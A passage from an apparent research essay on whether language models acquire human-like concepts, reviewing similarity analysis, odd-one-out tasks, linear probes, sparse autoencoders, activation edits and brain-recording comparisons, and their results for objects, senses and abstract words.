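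His other examples are closer to ordinary writing. Predicting the results section of a scientific paper well means anticipating findings that the scientists had to wait for. Predicting someone's next mistake requires understanding the person well enough to anticipate it, which the person doesn't need to do to make the mistake. He concludes that predicting text is a different and harder task than being a human, and that it would be surprising if models came to think as people do in order to perform it.

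Many readers objected to *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*. One commenter called its comparison of difficulty a type error, arguing that part of what a human brain does is predict its own sensory input, and that without limits on performance this task is about as hard as predicting the internet. Astral Codex Ten's *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* similarly argues that people are "next-sense-datum" predictors, so a prediction objective cannot be what separates models from us. Yudkowsky replied to the commenter that he had meant only to rebut the idea that a system trained on human text can never become smarter than the text.

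That narrower claim seems right, but we can learn little about ontology from it. Another reader noticed that a task has to be different, rather than harder, to produce different thinking. Factoring large numbers would take extraordinary skill, but it relies on concepts we already have, such as "prime" and "product". An exchange between dxu and habryka in *Goal oriented cognition in "a single forward pass"* is limited evidence for the same reason. dxu asks whether a model trained on human text would need to reach human-level intelligence internally before its output matched what people write. habryka expects it to develop many abilities far beyond ours, such as memorising far more facts than anyone alive. A system can be superhuman in that way and still sort the facts into familiar categories.

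An invented case is a bigger problem for the hopeful claim. In a collection of old letters, some come from towns where lead pipes were slowly poisoning people and nobody knew it. Stomach pains, tiredness and bad temper come up more often in the letters from those towns. A variable that separated these towns from the others would help predict the letters, although none of the writers had a concept of lead poisoning. We have that concept today, so we could recognise the variable if we found it in a model. There may be other variables that we could not recognise.

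### Cheap variables and recorded ones

One answer to Yudkowsky is that real models have limited size and limited text to learn from. One commenter saw no reason to think they would ever come near perfect prediction, and said they would never manage to factor encryption keys, for example. Another pointed out that a transformer passes its input through only a few dozen fairly simple steps. He suggested that such a system might mostly learn the same obvious things brains learn, at least until developers make it much larger.

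Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers learn factored representations*, provide some evidence that models first learn whichever representation uses fewer dimensions. They ran five small hidden processes side by side and combined their outputs into single tokens, numbered 0 to 431, so a token's number did not show that it had parts. A model could represent every joint combination of hidden states, which takes 242 dimensions of activity, or track each process separately, which takes only 10. The models needed about 11 dimensions to account for 95% of the variation in their activity, so they had learned to track the processes separately, even when they had plenty of room for the larger representation.

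The researchers then sometimes replaced a token with a random one. This links the five processes, because any doubt about a token applies to what it suggests about all of them, so a model that treats them separately now predicts less accurately. The models still collapsed to about 10 dimensions within a few hundred training steps. They later expanded to recover the lost accuracy when the noise was heavy, but kept the smaller representation when it was light.

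This supports the idea that models begin with simple, separable variables, but the researchers had built those variables into the data. Whether models trained on real text would begin with human concepts depends on how much of the text's structure comes from the way people think. Much of it plausibly does, since someone who writes about an oak has already divided the scene into a tree, a field and a sky, and that division affects every sentence. A model could predict the description without using the writer's categories, but this would usually take more computation. The experiment also gives a reason for caution, because the models stopped using the simple scheme once the gain in accuracy was large enough, and larger models have the capacity for more of these gains.

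A corpus also contains only what people recorded. Nobody's words depend on the position of one sap molecule, so a model isn't rewarded for representing it. This rules out a great deal, but models can still represent things the writers weren't aware of, as the letters about the poisoned towns show. Text can also carry traces that a reader would have no reason to suspect. Jerpelea describes an experiment in which George Morgulis and John Hewitt (2026) pushed a model's activity in a chosen direction while it wrote sequences of random numbers. When they trained another model on the numbers, it inherited the same direction.

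### Log files and word fragments

In *Some thoughts on human abstractions*, Gao gives a reason to doubt that models will think like us. Predicting internet text is a very odd task that people are bad at, and much of the text is log files and other machine output rather than human writing. When several phrasings mean the same thing, a model also has to learn exactly how often each one occurs, which a person doesn't need to know to understand them.

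In the tokeniser that Gao describes, "tree" with or without a capital letter, and with or without a space in front, makes four separate tokens, numbered 21048, 5509, 27660 and 12200. A model has to learn from the text that they are related. A tree in a forest and a tree in computer science share the same tokens, so the model also has to work out from the context which one the writer means.

Gao's point is a stronger reason to expect extra variables than to expect human concepts to be missing. The training loss rewards a model for tracking spaces, formats and the relative frequency of synonyms, most of which are of little use to people. But in the experiment with five combined processes, the token numbers hid the structure completely, and the models still recovered it in the first stage of processing, where each token gets its initial representation. If the concept "tree" helps predict what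 people write, four arbitrary numbers are unlikely to keep a large model from finding it, although the model may find people's way of judging what counts as a tree rather than trees themselves.

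## How a model's concepts are compared with people's

Next-token prediction can lead a model to represent "tree", but also things that only resemble it, so researchers have to measure what a particular model has learned. They can't match a model's parts to a person's, because nobody knows which artificial neuron corresponds to which part of a brain. Some methods instead compare patterns of similarity among concepts in the model and in people. Others search the model's activity for a concept, or change that activity and see what the model does differently.

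### Similarity tables

Representational similarity analysis (RSA) assumes that two systems have similar concepts if they treat the same things as alike. Researchers choose some items, measure how similar each pair is for people and for the model, and correlate the two sets of numbers. *Representational geometry* explains that with this method, researchers don't have to match voxels (the small blocks of brain tissue that a scanner measures) to the units of a network, which is difficult and generally needs a separate experiment.

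Suppose the items are oak, rose, chair and stool, which make six pairs. Two groups of people rate the similarity of each pair from 0 to 10. Researchers give the model text about each item, record the activity in one layer, and calculate the cosine similarity between the patterns of activity for each pair. Cosine similarity is 1 when two patterns point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles.

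| Pair | People, group 1 | People, group 2 | Model |
|---|---|---|---|
| chair–stool | 9 | 7 | 0.85 |
| oak–rose | 6 | 8 | 0.70 |
| oak–chair | 4 | 3 | 0.40 |
| oak–stool | 3 | 4 | 0.45 |
| rose–chair | 2 | 1 | 0.30 |
| rose–stool | 1 | 2 | 0.20 |

Ratings and cosines use different scales, so researchers often compare only the order of the pairs, with Spearman's correlation:

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1)),

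where n is the number of pairs and d is the difference between a pair's two ranks. Group 1 and the model disagree only about whether an oak is more like a chair or a stool. Two pairs are one rank out, so Σd² is 2 and ρ is 1 − 12/210, or about 0.94.

A score of 0.94 means that the model orders these pairs much as group 1 does, but it doesn't show that each of the model's patterns corresponds to the right item. If the patterns for "chair" and "stool" were swapped, the score would still be 0.94, because the two items are related to oak and rose in nearly the same way. Of the 24 ways to assign the four labels to the model's patterns, two reach 0.94, the original and the swapped one, so a random assignment would produce such a score one time in twelve. Real studies use many more items for this reason.

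Researchers usually record dissimilarity instead of similarity. *A Toolbox for Representational Similarity Analysis* describes the standard table, in which the diagonal compares each item with itself and is zero by definition. *Avoiding illusory effects in representational similarity analysis* (2017) warns about mishandling the diagonal. The diagonal entries are the same for every system, so including them inflates the correlation. In the example, including all four would raise the score of a model whose other six values are unrelated to people's from about zero to about 0.77.

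### The human ceiling

The correlation between the two groups of people is 0.83, while the model's correlation with group 2 is 0.89. On this test, the model agrees with each group better than the groups agree with each other, so we couldn't reasonably expect it to do better. The agreement between one group of people and another is called the human ceiling, and a model's score is hard to interpret without it. A score of 0.60 would be about as good as possible if people agreed with one another at 0.62, but would fall far short if they agreed at 0.95.

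*Statistical inference on representational geometries* explains that even a perfect model of the group would score below 1, since individuals differ and measurements are noisy. Researchers can put upper and lower bounds on this ceiling, the highest score a model could reach. The upper bound is the score of the table that best fits all the participants, which no model can beat. For the lower bound, researchers find the best table for everyone except one participant, test it on that person, and repeat this for each participant. *Representational Similarity Alignment of Figurative Language in Humans and Large Language Models* (2026) uses a simpler method, splitting the participants into two random groups and comparing them.

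The ceiling also depends on how much averaging researchers do. *Representations in vision and language converge in a shared, multidimensional space* (2025) compared some people's similarity judgments of pictures with other people's judgments of descriptions of the same scenes. The correlation was 0.781 between the two groups' average judgments, but 0.161 between individuals. Averaging cancels out noise and personal differences, so a model's score of 0.5 might be well short of the ceiling when compared with the average but would be suspiciously high when compared with individuals.

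### How similarity scores mislead

Some scores are high even for systems that have nothing in common. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, examined centered kernel alignment (CKA), a popular relative of RSA that builds its score from the covariances between two systems' neurons. If two neurons are unrelated, their covariance over n test items is still not exactly zero. Its average square is 1/(n − 1) when each neuron's activity has a variance of one. Two layers with d₁ and d₂ neurons have d₁d₂ such pairs, so the expected total is

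d₁d₂ / (n − 1).

After CKA normalizes its scores, the score expected by chance still grows with the number of neurons relative to the number of items. A wider model can therefore look more human-like even if its concepts are no closer to people's.

Searching for the best match between two models makes chance similarity a bigger problem. Researchers rarely know which layer to use, so they often try every layer and report the highest score. Two models with 32 layers each have 1,024 pairs of layers, and the highest of 1,024 chance scores will usually be well above the average. When Gröger and colleagues tested this with random numbers in place of models, the highest score rose with the number of layers, although there was no real similarity.

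Their remedy is to shuffle which item goes with which and recalculate the score many times, repeating the search for the best layer each time, then take the value τ that only 5% of the shuffled scores exceed. If s is the real score, the corrected score is (s − τ)/(1 − τ), or zero if s is below τ. If s is 0.60 and τ is 0.50, the corrected score is 0.20. Measures based only on whether two systems agree about each item's nearest neighbours need much less correction, because with 10 neighbours and 1,024 items, unrelated systems have only about 1% of neighbours in common. The correction removed much of the evidence that different AI models grow more alike as they improve, but the agreement about neighbours remained.

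The choice of items can also produce high scores. If every photograph of an animal has grass in it and every photograph of furniture has a wall, a system that sorts by background will produce much the same table as one that recognises animals. *Inferring DNN-brain alignment using representational similarity analyses can be problematic* argues that two systems can easily get a high similarity score even if they work differently.

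Comparisons can also make two networks look less alike than they are. *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024) found that two networks working out whether a sum is odd or even can look less like each other than each looks like a network doing an easier task. This happens because simple features can dominate a network's activity even when it also computes harder ones. *Not all solutions are created equal* (2026) shows mathematically that, in a simplified kind of network, RSA tracks what the network does only if constraints allow only one pattern of similarities.

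For AI safety, the most serious fault may be that a single score covers all the concepts. A set of 100 concepts makes 4,950 pairs, and "honesty" appears in only 99 of them. If a model matched people's judgments on every other pair but its similarities for "honesty" were random, its correlation would still be about 0.98. Researchers can check for such a mismatch by scoring each concept separately.

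### The odd-one-out task

In the odd-one-out task, people see three objects and pick the one that fits least. Picking the lion from a lion, a banjo and a guitar means judging the banjo and the guitar to be the most similar pair. The similarity of two objects is measured as the share of trials containing both in which people pick the third object. Researchers vary the third object because it affects the answer. In *Core dimensions of human material perception*, people judged chrome similar to moonstone when the third material was paper, but not when it was tin.

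Many of these studies use the THINGS collection of 1,854 objects. These make 1.06 billion possible triplets, too many to test them all. *THINGS-data, a multimodal collection of large-scale datasets for investigating object representations* reports that 1.46 million judgments were enough to give each object a score on 49 properties, such as "colourful" or "animal-related". Those scores predicted people's choices on new triplets almost as well as the variation in people's choices allows.

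Researchers can get a model's answer from its activity or ask for it directly. To use the activity, they find the two of the three objects whose patterns are most similar and count the third as the odd one out. The score is the share of triplets where this choice matches a person's, and guessing would score one third. *Aligning machine and human visual representations across abstraction levels* also uses a learned transformation, x′ = Wx + b, to bring a network's patterns x closer to human judgments. A high score after this step means that the network's activity holds the information people rely on, but not that the network sorts objects as people do without the transformation.

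Studdiford, Rogers and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering the Computational Ingredients of Human-Like Representations in Large Language Models*, asked 77 models directly. On each trial, a model read the names of three objects and had to say which of two was more similar to the third. The researchers collected 35,000 answers per model about 128 objects and turned them into a map with 30 dimensions, on which objects that a model judged similar were close together. They then rotated, scaled and shifted each model's map to fit the human one as closely as possible, a step called Procrustes alignment, and calculated

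R² = 1 − (remaining squared error) / (total variation in the human map).

R² is 1 if the maps match perfectly after this adjustment.

Instruction-tuned models scored clearly higher than models without that training. Studdiford and colleagues also saw tighter clusters of related objects in the instruction-tuned models' maps. But this training probably adds little to what a model has already learned about lions and banjos from billions of sentences, so part of the gain may come from being better at answering in the requested form. The same worry applies to people, since the wording of the question affects what they compare. In *Disentangling objects' contextual associations from perceptual and conceptual attributes*, one version of the task asked which items looked most similar and suggested thinking about size, colour and shape, while another asked which were most similar conceptually and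 suggested thinking about what they are for.

The highest score a model can get on triplet comparisons can be well below 100%, because people disagree with each other. For *Perceptual dimensions of wood materials*, researchers collected four answers to each of 1,218 triplets, with two possible answers each time. All four answers agreed for 47% of the triplets, three agreed for 36%, and the rest split evenly. Someone who always gave the most common answer would match only about 82% of the individual answers, so a model that matched 77% would be about five percentage points below the maximum.

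### Linear probes

A similarity score says how a model arranges many items, but a researcher may want to know about one concept. A linear probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on a model's activity. They collect texts or images, label each one as an example of the concept or not, and record the activity h that each produces. They then adjust a direction w and a number b until

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b))

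is close to 1 for the examples and close to 0 for the others. If the probe also works on new items, the activity contains information that separates the two groups.

A probe can succeed without having found the intended concept. One layer of Gemma-2-2B, a small model, produces 2,304 numbers at each token. If we labelled 2,000 texts by tossing a coin, a linear probe could almost certainly use those numbers to separate heads from tails perfectly. It would fail on new texts, so researchers test probes on items they held back. That test can't show which property a probe has learned if two properties occur together in all the items. For example, a probe meant to detect lies may instead detect false statements.

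Lovering and Pavlick (2022), in *Unit Testing for Concepts in Neural Networks*, designed a way to reduce the risk that a probe detects something other than the intended concept. They drew images in 18 classes with made-up names such as "dax" and "blick". Each class combined one of three layouts, one of three shapes, and clean or fuzzy edges. A probe for "horizontal" trained only on daxes may pick up anything daxes have in common, so they also trained probes on several horizontal classes and tested them on classes the probes had not seen. They concluded that the networks passed tests of whether their labels followed the right visual property and whether the same internal concept appeared in different combinations.

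Probes test for whatever distinction the researchers chose, including ones that people hardly notice. When 150 people sorted the same images as the networks, their most common answer was right only 63% of the time, largely because people couldn't easily see whether edges were clean or fuzzy, while the networks could. A successful probe therefore shows that a model can make a distinction, but we need separate evidence that people make it too and that the model uses it.

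### Sparse autoencoders

With a sparse autoencoder, researchers don't have to choose a concept in advance. It is a second, smaller network that they train to rewrite a model's activity x as a combination of a few features from a long list:

f = σ(W_enc x + b_enc), x̂ = W_dec f + b_dec.

Here f gives the strength of each feature, x̂ is the rebuilt activity, and σ sets weak features to zero. Each column of W_dec is one feature's direction. Training keeps x̂ close to x while penalising the use of many features at once, roughly by minimising

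‖x − x̂‖² + λS(f),

where S(f) measures how much the autoencoder uses its features and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Researchers, or another language model, then read the passages on which a feature is active and give it a name. This can turn up a concept that nobody thought to look for, including one that people have no word for.

If the features were the model's own concepts, training a second autoencoder on the same activity should give the same list. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, tested this by changing only the random numbers from which training starts. They paired the features of two autoencoders to make the pairs as similar as possible, and counted a feature as shared if the cosine similarity between it and its match was at least 0.7. For Llama 3 8B, with 131,000 features per autoencoder, only 30% were shared.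 For a much smaller model, with 32,000 features per autoencoder, 42% were shared. Many features that appeared in only one autoencoder still had clear, accurate descriptions, so a feature being easy to name is little evidence that the model uses it as a unit.

Which concepts are on the list also depends on its length. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, moved features from larger autoencoders into smaller ones. Some improved the smaller autoencoder's reconstruction because they carried information it had missed. Others only recombined features it already had. For example, a small autoencoder might have features for "blue" and "square", while a large one has a feature for "blue square", because using one feature instead of two reduces the penalty. When the researchers trained another autoencoder on the features, a feature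 for Einstein split into "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person", among others. Whether "Einstein" is one concept or several seems to depend on the length of the list the researcher chose.

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, give reason to worry less. They trained 96 autoencoders on GPT-2, an older and smaller model, and found that a feature had a close match in about 75% of the other autoencoders on average. The features that hardly ever reappeared mostly responded to word fragments, punctuation and other surface details, and removing four times as many of them did less damage to GPT-2's predictions than removing stable ones. These unstable features also tended to lie in the same region of GPT-2's activity from one autoencoder to the next, so the autoencoders may be describing the same region with different sets of directions. However,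 the 75% comes from autoencoders with only 16,000 features, and Paulo and Belrose found less overlap as the number of features grew.

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) ran a harder test in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*. They built artificial activity from 3,200 known features, some much rarer than others. Their autoencoders accounted for 71% of the variation in the activity, but three of the four types they tried recovered only 7–9% of the true features, nearly all of them common ones. The fourth recovered 43%. They also trained autoencoders on real models, with parts of each autoencoder fixed at random values. These scored almost as well as ordinary autoencoders on how easily their features could be described (0.87 against 0.90). An autoencoder may therefore find no feature for honesty even if the model has the concept, perhaps because honesty rarely came up in the text.

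### Changing the activity

A model can carry information that it never uses, so researchers also interfere with it. To remove a concept, they can take a direction w of length one, such as one that a probe found, and replace the activity h with

h′ = h − (w·h)w.

The new activity has no component along w. If the model relied on that direction for the concept, it should do worse on tasks that need the concept and about as well as before on other tasks. Researchers can also strengthen a direction by adding a multiple of w. Balcells and colleagues intervened on belief states in this general way.

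Lovering and Pavlick applied the removal test to their networks. Removing "horizontal" should have reduced the networks to guessing on classes that depend on the layout. The networks did not meet this standard, and Lovering and Pavlick left open whether the networks' concepts cause their behaviour. The result is hard to interpret because the test removed only the strongest direction for each concept. A network could have kept the same information in other directions or in a form that a linear method can't detect.

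Changing a direction can also alter a model's behaviour even if the model doesn't normally use that direction as a unit. Korznikov and colleagues scored how precisely researchers could edit a model's output by changing individual features, and autoencoders with partly random features scored 0.73, compared with 0.72 for fully trained ones. A large change may produce activity that no real input would. The evidence that a model uses a direction is stronger when a small change has the predicted effect, leaves other behaviour alone, and works better than a random change of the same size.

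### Brain recordings

To compare a model with a brain, researchers record brain activity while people read, listen or look at pictures, and give the model the same material. They can then apply RSA with brain activity in place of ratings. *Language models align with brain regions that represent concepts across modalities* (2025) did this for 180 concepts, presented as sentences, pictures and groups of words, and compared the model's 180-by-180 table with the table for each brain region. Researchers can also fit a linear regression that predicts each voxel's activity from the model's activity, then test it on material that was not used to fit it.

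Brain recordings are noisy, so the raw scores are often low and the ceiling matters even more. *Feature-space selection with banded ridge regression* describes estimating the ceiling by repeating the same material, because no model can predict activity that changes between repetitions. People experience a story differently the second time they hear it, so *Shared functional specialization in transformer-based language models and the human brain* compares each person's recording with the average over everyone who heard the story. If the ceiling were 0.20, a correlation of 0.10 would be half the highest score any model could achieve.

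A good fit means that the model's activity and a brain region's activity vary with some of the same properties of the material, but it gives little information about which ones. *Same Cause; Different Effects in the Brain* (2022) reports a simulation of two brain regions in which the researchers knew what caused the activity. They varied how far the regions responded to the same properties, but both kinds of score stayed about the same. The study of 180 concepts also reports only each model's best layer and setting, and Gröger and colleagues' results suggest checking how high a best score gets by chance. Cai, Schuck and colleagues warn in *Representational structure or task structure?* (2019) that the usual way of estimating brain activity from scans can itself create some of the similarity.

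### Presence, referent and use

The methods differ in how much they show about whether a model has a concept (presence), whether that concept refers to what people mean (referent), and whether the model relies on it (use).

| Method | Presence | Referent | Use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity tables | Good evidence for a whole set of concepts, weak for any one | Little, since similar items can trade places | None |
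| Odd-one-out task | Similar to tables, but the answers also depend on the wording | Little, unless it includes close lookalikes | Some, if the model answers for itself |
| Linear probe | Good evidence that the information is there | As good as the examples that separate the concept from what usually accompanies it | None |
| Sparse autoencoder | Suggestive if a feature turns up, and little evidence if none does | Depends on how well someone names the feature | None without a further test |
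| Changing the activity | Good, if the change has the expected effect and a random one does not | Little on its own | The best available |
| Brain recordings | Evidence of shared information, not of a particular concept | Little | None |

The hardest thing to establish is what a model's concept refers to. One of the more direct tests is Lovering and Pavlick's use of minimal pairs, which are images that are identical except for one property, such as shape. They checked whether the network's answer changed when the property did. For "lie", a minimal pair might be the same false sentence from a speaker who believes it and from one who doesn't. A probe that tracks lying would separate the two, while one that tracks falsehood would treat them alike. The method can't be used for cases that people are unable to judge, because someone has to write the pairs and know the right answers.

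## What the comparisons find for words, objects and abstract ideas

Language models are most like people when they sort everyday objects, and they differ most when they list what an abstract word brings to mind. For emotions, the result depends on how researchers ask the question. The hopeful claim that training on human language gives models a human-like ontology is mostly about concepts such as honesty and fairness, so success with objects supports it only indirectly.

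### Everyday objects

The largest set of human judgments about objects consists of 4.7 million odd-one-out choices, which 12,340 people made from photographs in the THINGS collection. Du and colleagues (2025) compared people's judgments of these objects with those of ChatGPT-3.5, which works from text, and Gemini Pro Vision 1.0, which also accepts images. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) reports that Du and colleagues summarised each set of choices with 66 dimensions. The models' dimensions were easy to name, such as "animal-related" and "fine-grained pattern". They matched the dimensions behind people's choices well, as well as activity in brain regions that respond to faces and to places.

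Nobody gave the models these dimensions, so the result is good evidence that models pick up people's main ways of sorting objects. But objects involve only a narrow range of ideas. *Aligning MLLMs with the Latent Structure of Human Cognition* (2026) lists 66 dimensions behind people's choices, and the first 36 include "food-related", "metallic or artificial", "long or thin" and "red". The ones closest to social or evaluative ideas are "body-related or people-related", "valuable or precious", "weapon-related or danger-related" and a stereotype of what is feminine. A model could therefore match people on all of these dimensions without having an abstract social concept such as a promise.

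Among the 77 models that Studdiford and colleagues tested, the best, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, explained about half of the variation in the human map of the objects (R² = 0.492). GPT-J-6B, from 2021, explained 2.5% (R² = 0.025). Larger models tended to score higher (r = 0.45 for the number of parameters), as did models trained on more text (r = 0.33), but neither size nor the amount of text explained anything more once the researchers put all the models' properties into one regression. Instruction tuning was the strongest predictor, and wider layers and the ability to process longer texts also predicted higher scores. Vocabulary size made no difference. Models trained on images as well as text scored lower than comparable text-only models, though the study included few of them.

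Instruction tuning raises scores greatly in some model families. Qwen2.5-7B scored 0.104 as a base model and 0.459 after tuning. A gain that large probably comes more from learning to answer in the requested form than from learning new concepts. Later training may lower scores. When developers trained OLMo 7B, an open model, with reinforcement learning on questions that have checkable answers, its score fell from 0.357 to 0.241. The larger OLMo 13B hardly changed (0.406 to 0.414), and two models are too few to tell whether this kind of training makes a model's categories less human-like.

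Two further comparisons suggest that the test doesn't require much understanding. FastText, an older method that gives each word a fixed list of numbers based on the words that tend to appear near it, scored notably well despite being far smaller than any of the language models. GPT-5.4 scored below some of the open models, although it does much better than they do on standard benchmarks. Models seem able to learn much of how people group objects from which words occur together, and more capable models don't necessarily group objects more like people do.

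Studdiford and colleagues give no human ceiling for R², so we can't say how much of the unexplained half of the variance a model could predict. Some of it probably can't be predicted from names, because people saw photographs while the models read names. Two objects may look alike to a person because both photographs are mostly red. Some names are also ambiguous. On the list of 128 objects, "bow" means a knotted ribbon and "wrap" means a sandwich, but the names alone don't show this. The models matched people less well on words with several meanings. They matched better on objects that people rate as concrete or typical, and better on furniture and containers than on animals and food.

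*Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) avoided the problem of ambiguous names by using descriptions. The researchers gave LLaMA3-70B, an open model from Meta, example descriptions paired with the right words, then a new description such as "Earth's natural satellite", for which it had to supply the word "moon". With 24 examples, it gave the exact word 89% of the time. The researchers then used the model's activity at that point as its representation of the concept and compared it with human judgments.

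| Test | LLaMA3-70B | Separate numbers for each meaning of a word | FastText |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity of word pairs (Spearman's ρ) | 0.776 | 0.513 | 0.464 |
| THINGS odd-one-out choices (guessing gives 33%) | 52.4% | 49.7% | 43.5% |

The word pairs come from SimLex-999, a list on which older methods do badly because it separates similarity from association. "Coast" and "shore" are similar, while "clothes" and "closet" are only associated. LLaMA3-70B's large lead on this list is a stronger result than its lead on the THINGS choices. There, an older method that simply represents each meaning of a word separately achieves about 70% of LLaMA3-70B's advantage over FastText.

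To test whether the model was just looking words up, the researchers included the new description among the examples with a wrong label, such as a random string. When this was the only example, the model copied the wrong label. As they added correct examples of other concepts, it switched to the right word. The model could therefore use the relations among concepts to override a false definition, which a lookup table can't do.

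### Whether the structure holds from task to task

An earlier study gave a reason to doubt that models have stable concepts. In *Conceptual structure coheres in human cognition but not in large language models* (2023), people listed the features of 30 items and answered triplet questions about them. A three-dimensional map built from 90% of the triplet answers predicted the rest 75% of the time, as often as people agreed with each other. Conceptual structure was consistent across methods in people but not in models. *Evaluating Steering Techniques using Human Similarity Judgments* (2025) describes the models' structure as varying with the task, and people's as consistent even across cultures.

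If that is right, it is a problem for anyone who wants to make a concept an AI system's goal, because the concept they find with one task may not be the one the system uses in another. Xu and colleagues provide a partial answer. They compared the similarities among LLaMA3-70B's concepts after a few examples with the similarities after 120. The correlation rose from 0.800 with one example to 0.970 with 24, so the structure barely depended on which examples the model saw. But the task was the same throughout, so the result doesn't show whether the structure would hold on a different task.

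### Typical and untypical members

People see some members of a category as more typical than others; most would call a robin a better example of a bird than a penguin. *From Tokens to Thoughts* (2025) concludes that models broadly agree with people about which things belong in a category but much less about how typical each one is. Similarly, the models Studdiford and colleagues tested agreed with people most about typical objects. When Xu and colleagues plotted LLaMA3-70B's concepts, the human categories stood out more clearly than with older methods, which is evidence about category boundaries but not about typicality.

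It matters little if an AI arranges the less typical birds differently than people do. The typical case of dishonesty is a flat lie told for gain, and less typical cases include a white lie, a true statement that misleads, and silence when someone is about to make a mistake. An AI that agreed with us about flat lies but arranged the other cases differently would pass most tests of whether it has the concept. It would go wrong in the cases people argue about, where they most need to know how it will behave.

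### Senses and movement

A model trained only on text has never tasted anything or picked anything up, so we might expect it to fail on concepts tied to the senses. *The Grounding Gap* (Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou, 2026) describes a study by Qihui Xu and colleagues (2025) that compared models' ratings of words with two large collections of human ratings. One covers 5,500 words on nine scales, including how pleasant and how exciting they are. The other records how strongly people connect some 40,000 words with each sense and with bodily action. The models matched people well on scales that don't involve the senses or movement and less well on those that do.

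Results from newer models suggest that the gap with people has closed for the senses. Chlapanis and colleagues repeated an older experiment in which people rated, on a scale of 1 to 7, how strongly they relate 751 nouns to each of 14 dimensions, from colour to morality. On the five sensory dimensions, Gemini 3 Flash's ratings correlated with people's at 0.889 and Claude Opus 4.6's at 0.868. Larger versions of the same model did much better. Gemma 3's correlation rose from −0.086 with 4 billion parameters to 0.704 with 27 billion, and Llama 3.1's rose from −0.161 with 8 billion to 0.729 with 70 billion. Training on images doesn't seem to explain the improvement, since Qwen3 8B, which takes only text, scored 0.807, while Qwen3-VL 8B, which also takes images, scored 0.300.

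Models still score poorly on movement. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.119, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite scored slightly below zero, and larger models in the same family were often no better. But this score comes from a single dimension, "self-motion", which some models may have interpreted as whether a thing moves by itself, while people were thinking of moving their own bodies.

The sensory results favour the view that models acquire human concepts from text, because people write a great deal about what things look and taste like. But the models' task is to give a number describing what people associate with a word, which they can do by predicting what people would say. The results are therefore much better evidence that models know about people's concepts than that they think with them.

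### What abstract words bring to mind

Chlapanis and colleagues also ran a test that gives the model less help. They gave 21 models the instructions from two experiments in which people had listed the properties, situations or associations that a word brought to mind. In the first experiment, the models listed four properties for each of 293 abstract nouns. In the second, they listed five for each of 236 abstract words, half of them words for emotions. Another model then sorted the answers into four categories, which in the first experiment were the senses and movement, inner states and emotion, social matters, and verbal associations. For each word, the researchers calculated the share of answers in each category, then correlated the models' shares with people's.

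| Task | Best model's correlation with people | Human ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| Listing properties of 293 abstract nouns | 0.375 | 0.974 |
| Listing properties of 236 abstract words | 0.361 | 0.909 |
| Listing properties of 119 concrete words | 0.531 | 0.920 |
| Rating 751 nouns on 14 dimensions | 0.760 | 0.78 or 0.89 |

On abstract words, the models resembled one another much more than they resembled people. Larger models were not reliably closer to people. Llama 3.1 did better with 70 billion parameters than with 8 billion, but the largest Gemma model came last of the 21 models in the first experiment, and OpenAI's open model with 120 billion parameters did worse than the one with 20 billion. Qwen3 8B, a small model, came second, well ahead of Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The researchers conclude that scaling and more training on text will probably not close the gap.

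This is the strongest evidence against the hopeful claim among the comparisons here. Errors by Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, the model that sorted the answers, don't seem to explain the gap. It agreed with a human annotator on 67% of answers, while the two people who coded the original experiment agreed on 77%, but when a person recoded the answers of three leading models, the average correlation changed by only 0.014. Translation can't explain the gap either. The first experiment used English versions of words from a German study, but the second experiment gave nearly the same result.

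Models score higher on concrete words than on abstract ones, but even on concrete words the best model reaches 0.531 against a ceiling of about 0.92. The gap is therefore less specific to abstract concepts than the researchers suggest. Some of the shortfall must come from the listing task itself.

The ceiling also needs care. It compares the average answers of two groups of about 30 people, and averages agree far better than individuals do. The Spearman–Brown formula, which the researchers use to estimate their ceilings, also works in reverse. If the averages of two groups of N people correlate at r_N, then two single people should correlate at

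r₁ = r_N / (N − (N − 1) r_N) = 0.909 / (30 − 29 × 0.909) ≈ 0.25.

A typical person taking the same test as the models in the second experiment should then score about 0.48, not 0.91, because one person's answers should correlate with a group's average at about √(0.25 × 0.909). The best model scored 0.361, and most scored between 0.16 and 0.32.

On this estimate, the models are still less like the group than one of its members is, even though the researchers averaged ten runs of each model while a person answers once. But the gap is much smaller than the headline figures suggest. Running a model many times also doesn't make it equivalent to a group of people. When the researchers ran one small Gemma model 100 times, its score was only 0.013 higher than with ten runs. A model seems to give similar answers each time, whereas 30 people draw on different experiences when they think about a word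 like "justice".

Results on the rating task were very different. The best model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, reached 0.760, and most of the leading models were close behind. The researchers put the ceiling at 0.89 in one place and 0.78 in another. The lower figure is the agreement they expect between two groups of about 24 people, so Claude Sonnet 4.6 agrees with the group about as well as a second group would. A perfect model would have no noise of its own, so it could reach about √0.78, or 0.88, against a single group. That is about 0.12 higher than Claude Sonnet 4.6's score.

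The two tasks concern similar knowledge but give opposite impressions, the kind of task-dependence criticized in the 2023 study. Chlapanis and colleagues take this to mean that models have the dimensions people use but don't use them in a human way when producing words freely.

### Stories and brain activity

Hong, Shao and Feng (2026), in *Large language models selectively converge with human-shared neural semantic representations*, compared models with people using brain activity shared by a speaker and listeners. They recorded a Mandarin speaker's brain activity as the speaker retold eight stories, then used the same method on 22 people as they listened to the retellings. Twenty other people and five models, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4.1, rated the 766 nouns and verbs in the stories on ten dimensions, such as space, time, emotion and socialness. The researchers used these ratings to predict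 the speaker's brain activity, then used that prediction to predict the listeners' activity, controlling for the sound of the words.

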